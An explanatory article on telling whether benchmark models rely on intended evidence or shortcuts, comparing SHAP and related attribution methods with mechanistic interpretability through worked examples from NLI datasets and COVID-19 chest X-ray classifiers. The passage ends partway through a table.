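# Checking whether a model uses task-relevant information or shortcuts on benchmarks: SHAP attributions and mechanistic interpretability

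## Benchmark scores, shortcuts and the two families of methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score doesn't show how the model reached its answers, so two models can both score 90% when one uses the evidence the question-writers had in mind and the other uses an accidental pattern in how they wrote the questions. Researchers have two main families of methods to distinguish these cases. Feature attribution, of which SHAP is the best-known method, divides the credit for an answer among the parts of the input. Mechanistic interpretability traces and alters the computation inside the model.

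A model can do much better than guessing on natural language inference benchmarks without doing the task. The task is to compare two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the test questions right on SNLI, then a standard dataset for the task, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied text, the same method scored about 53% against a baseline of about 35%.

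Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis per label, and the quick methods they used left clues to the label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction was that she is *not* taking money for them, and the neutral hypothesis added a purpose, helping to provide for her family. Across the dataset, words like "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, and generic words like "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Length was also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

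The result and the dataset are old, but the problem remains when a language model replaces the crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on a set written by GPT-4.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that see both the premise and the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into "Easy" questions, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three models scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They may well be right, but the split can't establish this, because the Hard questions might also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues, and 72.7% is still more than twice what guessing would give. *Rigorous Interpretation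 Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily use the one-sentence cues at test time, even when the training data contained them. The hypothesis-only classifier's 67% accuracy therefore shows that a shortcut was available, but not whether a given model used it.

### What "verification" can mean

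In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The word also refers to the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the right answer on the benchmark but isn't what the designers set out to test, and stops predicting it when conditions change. Task-relevant information is the part of the input, or the knowledge, that the designers intend a solver to use.

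In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network was very accurate on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes moved. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) fit the original pictures equally well, so no test with that layout could have shown which one the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". This means that no method can classify a cue as a shortcut by looking at the model alone, because someone has to specify what the test was meant to measure.

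When researchers report that they have verified that a model uses the premise, they could mean any of these:

- The premise has an effect. Change it, and the answer or the model's confidence changes.
- The premise is necessary. Take it away, and the model loses the right answer.
- No shortcut would have sufficed. Nothing in the input except the intended information could have produced the score.

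Showing that the premise affects a model's output is easy but proves little, because a model could rely almost entirely on negation words and still shift slightly when the premise changes. Showing that the model needs the premise is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut can depend on the relation between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could exploit this difference by counting shared words, which requires the premise every time but involves no inference.

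People usually want to claim that there are no shortcuts at all, but this is the hardest claim to support because it covers everything in the data, while tests check one suspected cue at a time. A benchmark can also contain shortcuts that a particular model doesn't use, as Srikanth and Rudinger's finding illustrates.

### Shapley values and SHAP

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to one model output. SHAP borrows its scoring rule from cooperative game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ is at work, and $N$ for the full staff of $n$ people. Employee $i$'s Shapley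 value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds on joining the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The formula therefore averages what $i$ adds on arrival over all possible arrival orders.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The players are now features of the input, and the explanation takes an additive form:

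$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it's absent, and $\phi_0$ is the output with every feature absent. They showed that only one set of scores of this form has three properties together. The scores add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input gets zero (missingness). And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its score doesn't fall (consistency).

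Take a multiple-choice item with two features, the question $q$ and the answer options $o$. Suppose the model gives the right answer these probabilities:

| Features present | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.25 |
| $q$ only | 0.55 |
| $o$ only | 0.45 |
| both | 0.85 |

If $q$ is added first, it contributes 0.30, and $o$ then contributes another 0.30. If $o$ is added first, it contributes 0.20, and $q$ then contributes 0.40. Averaging over the two orders gives $\phi_q = (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35$ and $\phi_o = (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25$. These sum to 0.60, the full rise from 0.25 to 0.85. The features' separate gains of 0.30 and 0.20 total 0.10 less than their joint gain, and the Shapley value splits that surplus evenly between them.

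In the third row, the question is hidden and the model still scores 0.45, compared with 0.25 for blind guessing, so it is using something in the options. That score is direct evidence of a shortcut. The SHAP value $\phi_o = 0.25$ combines the shortcut's effect with the legitimate contribution that the options make when the question is visible, which is one way SHAP values can mislead.

Two features require four evaluations of the model. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so a 30-word input would need over a billion evaluations. The usual alternative is to sample orders. This method starts with every feature absent, restores the features one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then repeats the process with new orders and averages each feature's changes. Sampling 200 orders of 30 words takes about 6,200 evaluations. Chen and colleagues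 note that the steps within each order run from the fully masked output to the full one, so the estimates always add up to the correct total, however few orders the user draws. The individual scores can still be noisy, and a correct total is not evidence that they have settled.

Before any of this arithmetic can start, the user has to make three choices, and each can change the answer.

The first step is to choose the features, which might be pixels, words, whole sentences or whole images. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) treats each word and each video frame as one feature, on the grounds that these are the smallest units that mean something to a person.

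Masking is the rule for making a feature absent. Pollard and Wray replace a word with blank space and set a frame's pixels to zero. A fixed replacement is simple, but *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that it can create unrealistic inputs and misleading scores. It also makes the result depend on an arbitrary reference point. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that takes sex as one input, with zero as the replacement value. A man's sex gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the model and the man are the same.

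The alternative is to replace the hidden features with values sampled from real data. Marginal sampling ignores the features still visible, while conditional sampling draws only values that fit them. Conditional sampling spreads credit across correlated features, including features the model never uses. In a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, for example, the index still received high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Marginal sampling avoids that error but gives the model combinations of values that don't occur in real life. This difference matters for detecting shortcuts, because a cue that merely correlates with the task-relevant information could look important under one method and irrelevant under the other.

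The last choice is the value function, the quantity to divide. It can be a probability, accuracy over many items, or a logit, which is the model's raw score for an answer before it is converted to a probability. In a two-way choice, a feature that raises the logit margin from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.9997, so it gets a large attribution on the logit scale and almost none on the probability scale.

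Two relatives of SHAP appear often in this literature. LIME masks random subsets of one input's features and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes this regression return Shapley values, and named the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

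Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and, for each feature, adds up how sensitive the output is to it along the way. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who applied this method to BERT-type models found that the models relied on function words and negations in the hypothesis.

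### Tools for looking inside the model

Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Mechanistic methods examine its internal computation, which in a language model means the computation inside a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final numbers into one logit for every possible next token. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so any real comparison of premise and hypothesis has to pass through them.

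Most experiments need a single metric, and the common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 2 means the model favours the first answer by about 7.4 to 1. Raising both logits equally doesn't change the difference.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists four variants: setting the component's output to zero, to its average, to random values, or to its value on another input. Setting it to zero is the crudest, because this may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the drop in performance then reflects that unfamiliar state as well as the loss of the component. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. If two attention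 heads carry the same cue, removing either one alone may change nothing, even though the model depends on the pair.

Activation patching is more delicate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and one position replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the Eiffel answer into the Colosseum run.

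Suppose the Paris-minus-Rome logit difference is 4 in the Eiffel run, −3 in the Colosseum run and 2.6 after the patch. The patch has recovered 5.6 of the 7 points between the runs, or 80%. Researchers repeat this across layers and positions to map where the information travels. The two prompts determine what the map can show. If they differ in both the shortcut and the relevant information, the map will include components that carry either.

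A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. One test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Path patching helps identify the connections because it changes what one component sends to another without changing what the first component sends elsewhere.

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to study what a model's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it, so a probe alone doesn't show that the information affects the answer.

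Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for properties without naming them beforehand. The SAE converts an activation $x$ of, say, a thousand numbers into a much longer list of features $f$, then rebuilds the activation from them as $\hat{x}$. Training typically minimises something like $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|$, where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and can delete or amplify it to see how the model's output changes.

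The names researchers give to features deserve caution. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers had found using chat-formatted text, but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They also imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons fires before every masculine word. Detecting doctors and detecting men are equivalent within that data, so only a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, or a doctor who isn't a man, can show which the neuron does. Similarly, someone who finds a "premise contradicts hypothesis" feature on SNLI can't tell whether it detects contradictions or negation words until they test it on contradictions without negation words.

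### The behavioural controls

Researchers can look for a shortcut with simpler methods that don't need access to the model's internals. An internal method should give them information that these simpler methods don't.

Withholding part of the input is the test that exposed the shortcut in SNLI. It has two forms, which are easily confused. Training a new model on the hypotheses alone tests the dataset, by showing how well a model could score using only a shortcut. Blanking the premise for a model already trained on both sentences tests that model, though on inputs unlike any it has seen. In both cases, the score needs to be compared with a score on the full input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a benchmark of questions designed to defeat existing models. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on it, but in the second and third of its three rounds, RoBERTa, a strong model of the time, did little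 better with both sentences, so removing the shortcut had not produced a model that could do the task.

A counterfactual edit changes one part of an input and keeps the rest fixed. The model's answer should change when an edit to the relevant information changes the correct answer, but not when the edit changes only the suspected cue. For example, the hypotheses "nobody is in the room" and "the room is empty" should get the same label. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing with images in which two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, which standard networks of the time labelled an elephant.

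Shifted data does the same on a larger scale, with a whole test set in which the cue no longer predicts the answer. HANS, one such set for inference, targets models that infer entailment from shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't entail "the lawyer thanked the judge", though both use the same words. Du and colleagues report that BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, loses more than 20% of its accuracy on shifted tests of language understanding. Geirhos and colleagues say a good shifted test should have a clear shift, a well-defined intended answer, and questions that current models struggle with. The last condition helps to find shortcuts, but it makes the test a poor basis for estimating how common they are, because it favors questions that models tend to get wrong.

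Edits and shifted test sets can test only for cues that somebody has already thought of. Withholding input can reveal a leak even when nobody has proposed a cue, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability could one day find shortcuts that people haven't already discovered and measure how much a trained model uses them. They rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none yet meets all three standards. An internal analysis of a model that concludes only that SNLI's hypotheses give away the label would repeat what a word-counting classifier showed in 2018.

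## Two models with the same SHAP values

When an item contains both a relevant cue and a shortcut, their SHAP values don't show how the model combines them. Suppose every item on a benchmark contains a relevant cue $g$ and a shortcut $s$. Model A answers correctly if either cue is present, and Model B only if both are. Both models score 100%. Let the value function of a set of cues be 1 if the model answers correctly with only those cues left in place, and 0 otherwise.

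| Cues left in place | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $g$ only | 1 | 0 |
| $s$ only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In model A, the first cue added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each cue comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets $(1+0)/2 = 1/2$. In model B, the first cue adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each cue again gets $1/2$. The two models have identical SHAP values, even though the shortcut alone raises A's output but not B's.

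This doesn't depend on the models being so extreme. If a model scores 0 with neither cue and 1 with both, the Shapley formula for two cues reduces to

$$\phi_g = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v(g) - v(s)}{2}.$$

The two single-cue scores affect the SHAP values only through their difference. A model that is right 30% of the time on either cue alone therefore gets the same values as one that is right 80% of the time. An auditor most wants to know how accurate the model is with the shortcut alone, and the SHAP values don't show this.

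*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a more general version of model B. Whenever the value is zero for every subset of features except the full set, all the features get equal shares. The paper's example is a model that multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, even though one is a hundred times larger than the other.

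Deleting the shortcut separates the two models, since A still answers correctly and B fails. This doesn't show that A is the sounder model, because A also answers correctly when $g$ is deleted and only the shortcut remains, which B can't do. The shortcut could therefore have produced A's whole score, even though A doesn't need it. Which model is worse depends on how conditions change, because B fails where the shortcut disappears and A gives confident answers where the evidence is missing.

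An interaction term also separates them. It measures how much the effect of the two cues together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = v(g,s) - v(g) - v(s) + v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction $I$ is $1-1-1+0 = -1$ in model A, where either cue is enough, and $1-0-0+0 = +1$ in model B, where both are required. The Shapley value adds half of $I$ to each cue's separate effect, so each cue gets $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ in A and $0 + 1/2 = 1/2$ in B. With two cues, the SHAP calculation already uses the four numbers needed to compute the interaction. With 30 words there are 435 pairs, and a pair's interaction can also depend on which other words are visible. It could be $+1$ when a third word is present and $-1$ when it's absent, which averages to zero. In practice, interactions are most useful when someone already suspects a particular pair or has grouped the input into a few large parts.

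### Credit for a cue the model never reads

The two models above use both cues, but a third model reads only $s$, and outputs 1 when $s$ is present and 0 when it isn't. In the data, half of the items contain both $g$ and $s$, and the other half contain neither. The model's average output is therefore 0.5. For an item with both cues the output is 1, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between them.

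How SHAP divides credit between the cues depends on whether the user fills in the hidden cue by conditional sampling or by marginal sampling, which ignores the visible cue. Researchers often call the marginal version interventional SHAP, because it shows the effect of setting one input while the others vary as usual.

| Cues kept | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
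| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $g$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| $s$ only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of $g$** | **0.25** | **0** |
| **SHAP value of $s$** | **0.25** | **0.5** |

In the "$g$ only" row, conditional sampling raises the expected output to 1 because $s$ is always present when $g$ is. This gives $g$ a SHAP value of $(0.5+0)/2 = 0.25$, even though the model never uses $g$. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to argue that interventional sampling is the right choice. The original SHAP paper defined the values with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an approximation, which Janzing et al. considered better than the definition.

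Conditional sampling misplaces some credit, but a worse problem for detecting shortcuts is that a model reading only $g$, as the benchmark's designers intended, also gets 0.25 and 0.25. The method runs the model only on inputs that occur in the data, where the two models always agree, so more samples cannot distinguish them.

Interventional SHAP distinguishes the two models, but only by running them on items where one cue is present and the other is absent, and the data contain no such items. This isn't a problem for a one-line rule, but a trained network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its SHAP values may partly reflect how it happens to extrapolate. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional values a catch-22. They also point out that conditional values change with the list of features, even when the model stays the same. For example, adding an exact copy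 of $s$ to the list gives three cues that always agree, and each one's share falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, defended SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They accepted that the two versions give different results but denied that this is a flaw, because each version suits a different question. In their first experiment, they took a model that predicted whether borrowers would default and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because conditional SHAP gives some credit to features that the model doesn't use. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of these genes, because conditional SHAP also gave credit to correlated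 genes that the fitted model had dropped.

I think their distinction holds up and favours the interventional version here, because a benchmark audit is about the model, not the world that produced the data. They also say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. The interventional version still runs the model on unfamiliar inputs, though, and they concede that the tension disappears only when the features are independent. A shortcut and the evidence it imitates never are. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy".

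### Credit for inputs that carry no data

The replacement for a hidden feature is still an input to the model, and it can receive credit of its own. Kamalov (2026) calls this phantom attribution in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. He trained models to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. For 307 people with complete records, he hid every combination of four costly kinds of data (MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype) and computed exact Shapley values over six kinds of data. He tried five ways of handling the gaps, including average values, statistical guesses and learned placeholders.

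All five assigned attribution to tests that the model had not received. On average, these tests accounted for 12% to 23% of the total attribution, and for 28% to 45% when all four kinds of data were missing.

The phantom share can depend heavily on the reference point. When Kamalov filled gaps with the training average and also measured attributions against that average, the phantom share was exactly zero. With a sample of real participants as the reference, the same strategy had a phantom share of 17.8%. The zero was an artefact. Replacing the average with itself changes nothing, so a missing test had to receive zero attribution regardless of how the model worked.

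The same artefact can hide a shortcut. Suppose an image classifier relies on a black border, and the user masks pixels by turning them black. Masking the border doesn't change the image, so the border gets a score of zero even if it determines every answer. Phantom credit can still be accurate about the model, because the filler can change the output. But it is a mistake to treat the filler's score as evidence about the patient or the blanked-out premise.

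### Answers stored in the weights

Careful masking doesn't help detect memorised answers. Suppose a benchmark question about buying 7 notebooks at 3 euros each leaked into the training data, and the model recalls that the answer is 21. The model still has to recognise the question, and it may do so from the "7" and the "3". If hiding either number breaks the recall, the value function is the same as model B's, and each number gets half of the credit. A model that multiplies 7 by 3 would get the same SHAP values. The attribution therefore credits the words a human marker would hope to see, but it can't show whether the model did any arithmetic.

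This happens because SHAP expresses the model's output as the sum of a starting value $\phi_0$ and a score for each part of the input, with no separate term for what the weights contain. If the model would give the answer even with the whole question blanked, that knowledge shows up in $\phi_0$. If it needs a prompt to retrieve the answer, SHAP credits the words that prompted it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested a related case using context attribution, which scores the passages that a language model receives along with a question. To know what had gone into the weights, the researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Their benchmark has 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from documents outside the training data. They compared attributions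 before and after fine-tuning.

Three of the four methods gave lower scores after fine-tuning. These three measure how much the probability of the response depends on each passage, and removing a passage matters less when its content is also in the weights. The ranking of the passages also changed. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means an identical order. When Trinh and colleagues adapted the methods to label each passage as already learned or new, the best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

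That last test is a little unfair, since nobody designed the methods to produce such labels and the researchers had to supply the rule for converting scores. They also showed the reverse of the notebook example, that relevant passages can get low scores because the model has other access to the information. The claim that a recalled item can give *high* scores to the relevant words rests on the arithmetic, not on their data. Both can happen because removing text from the input doesn't remove anything from the weights. Editing the question is more informative, because if it changes to 8 notebooks and the model still answers 21, the model was probably repeating a memorized answer.

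### The impossibility theorem

These examples are all constructed, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the failure is general under fairly mild conditions.

Their auditor wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves a short distance from its current value, and has only the attribution scores to go on. The theorem needs four things:

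- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data.
- The method is linear. If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The feature varies continuously near its current value, and the baseline data include values outside the range under examination.
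- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any specified way inside that range and follow simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the auditor wants to flag models that respond to the feature and clear those that don't. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of flagging any model that responds, and specificity is the lowest probability of clearing any model that doesn't. For every rule that uses only the attribution scores,

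$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An auditor's guaranteed chance of flagging any responsive model and guaranteed chance of clearing any unresponsive one can add up to at most 100%, which flipping a coin also achieves. For example, an auditor who guarantees a 90% chance of flagging any responsive model can guarantee at most a 10% chance of clearing an unresponsive one.

The proof relies on the baseline, which is the model's average output. If one model is flat near the current input and another slopes there, changing their outputs far from that input can shift their averages until both models get the same attribution. An auditor then can't tell from the scores which model responds to small changes in the input. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example of how a score can mislead in this way. Let $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and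 variance 1. At $x=1$ the output is 2 and the average is 0, so the SHAP value is $+2$. A person might take this as a reason to increase $x$, but the function is at its peak and any change lowers the output.

The guarantee covers the worst model in the class, and SHAP might work better on the models that training actually produces. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at identifying which features affected the output. Simpler local methods, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The networks were small and each image feature was a single pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger cues such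 as a whole word or watermark.

Because of its continuity condition, the theorem doesn't directly cover a negation word, which is either in the hypothesis or not. Models A and B show that SHAP can also fail to separate models whose cues have only two values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a small sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. If a cue is either present or absent, testing the model with the cue deleted takes only one extra evaluation per item.

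### Is the fault in Shapley values?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. (This is about the model's logic, and a shortcut can be relevant in this sense.) In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with just two features:

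| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and changing $x_2$ doesn't affect it because $x_1 = 1$ alone guarantees that output. But if all four rows are equally likely, SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.25. If $x_1$ were a suspected shortcut, an auditor who trusted its score would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

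The zero is correct because it averages two contributions that cancel. Adding $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while adding it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. The mathematics can fairly be defended on the grounds that SHAP is meant to explain why an output differs from the average, not to identify what guarantees it. But people who use SHAP to check for shortcuts usually read a zero as "the model doesn't use this". The reply by Chen, Janizek and colleagues came before both this objection and the impossibility theorem, so it addresses neither. A developer can also deliberately build a model that misleads an attribution audit, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the developer has a reason to want one.

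The critics have since narrowed their objection. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blamed only the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposed a corrected score that keeps Shapley's formula. The critics are now closer to SHAP's defenders, who also think the choice of value function is what matters.

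The correction replaces the average output with a logical test of whether the visible features guarantee the prediction. In a simple version, a set of features has value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the table above, $x_1$ then gets all the credit and $x_2$ gets none, which is correct. For models A and B, though, this value function is the same as the original one. Either cue alone guarantees a correct answer in A, while B needs both, so every cue still scores $1/2$.

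## Medical images: known and unknown shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such models and concluded that most of their performance came from shortcuts, such as the lettering on the images. Attribution maps helped identify these cues. However, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs, and found that explanations didn't reliably reveal them to people who didn't know what to look for.

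### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The published models had typically learned from positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this in their first training set, taking positives from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and negatives from ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Almost any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from.

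The second training set could still contain shortcuts, even though all its images came from the same region of Spain. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the collections covered different periods. Only 4.7% of the negatives were front-to-back views, in which the X-ray beam enters through the chest, compared with 58.1% of the positives.

The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on each set, then tested it on new images from the same set (internal) and on images from the other set (external). They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell from 0.992 internally to 0.76 externally for one training set, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. The models lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing.

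A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models had the same gap, so an overly flexible network wasn't the cause. The disease might also have looked different in the two sets, because papers tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of illness, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

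### Expected gradients and what the maps showed

To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues made maps with expected gradients, an attribution method that scores every pixel. It extends integrated gradients by averaging over many reference images $x'$ from a background set $D$ instead of using a single baseline. For a model with output $f$, the score of pixel $i$ in an image $x$ is

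$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is how far the reference image has been blended into $x$. Expected gradients is closely related to SHAP, and with the same background data the two methods' scores add up to the same total. But SHAP restores features one at a time, in every order, while expected gradients changes them all together.

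SHAP and expected gradients often agree, but not always. Suppose two features go from 0 to 1 and the model outputs their product, $x_1x_2$. Both methods give each feature 0.5. If the model outputs $x_1x_2^2$ instead, SHAP still gives each feature 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both features are present. Expected gradients gives $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ to $x_1$ and $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 2/3$ to $x_2$.

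DeGrave and colleagues wrote that methods of this kind are guaranteed to credit important pixels and not to credit unimportant ones. The second guarantee holds for a pixel that the model ignores completely, but the first can fail. If the output is $(x-0.5)^2$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output starts and ends at 0.25, so $x$ gets a score of zero even though the output changes in between. The method is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to it.

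The background set consisted of COVID-negative training images, so each map showed what made an X-ray differ from a typical negative one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would want. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters or symbols that identify the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each collection. Others highlighted the edges of the image or arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. For one positive X-ray, the most strongly highlighted regions were the bottom corners, outside the lungs. For another, the map highlighted only the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

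### Generated images and edited X-rays

The researchers then looked for differences between the positive and negative images without using the classifiers. They trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks, to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. They also trained it so that an image converted and then converted back would match the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image.

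The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. DeGrave told Physics World that the generators must therefore have been changing features the classifiers used. That follows, but the generators changed lungs and markers together, so the test doesn't show which changes affected the classifications.

Editing one feature at a time is more informative. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positives. For comparison, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size.

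| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
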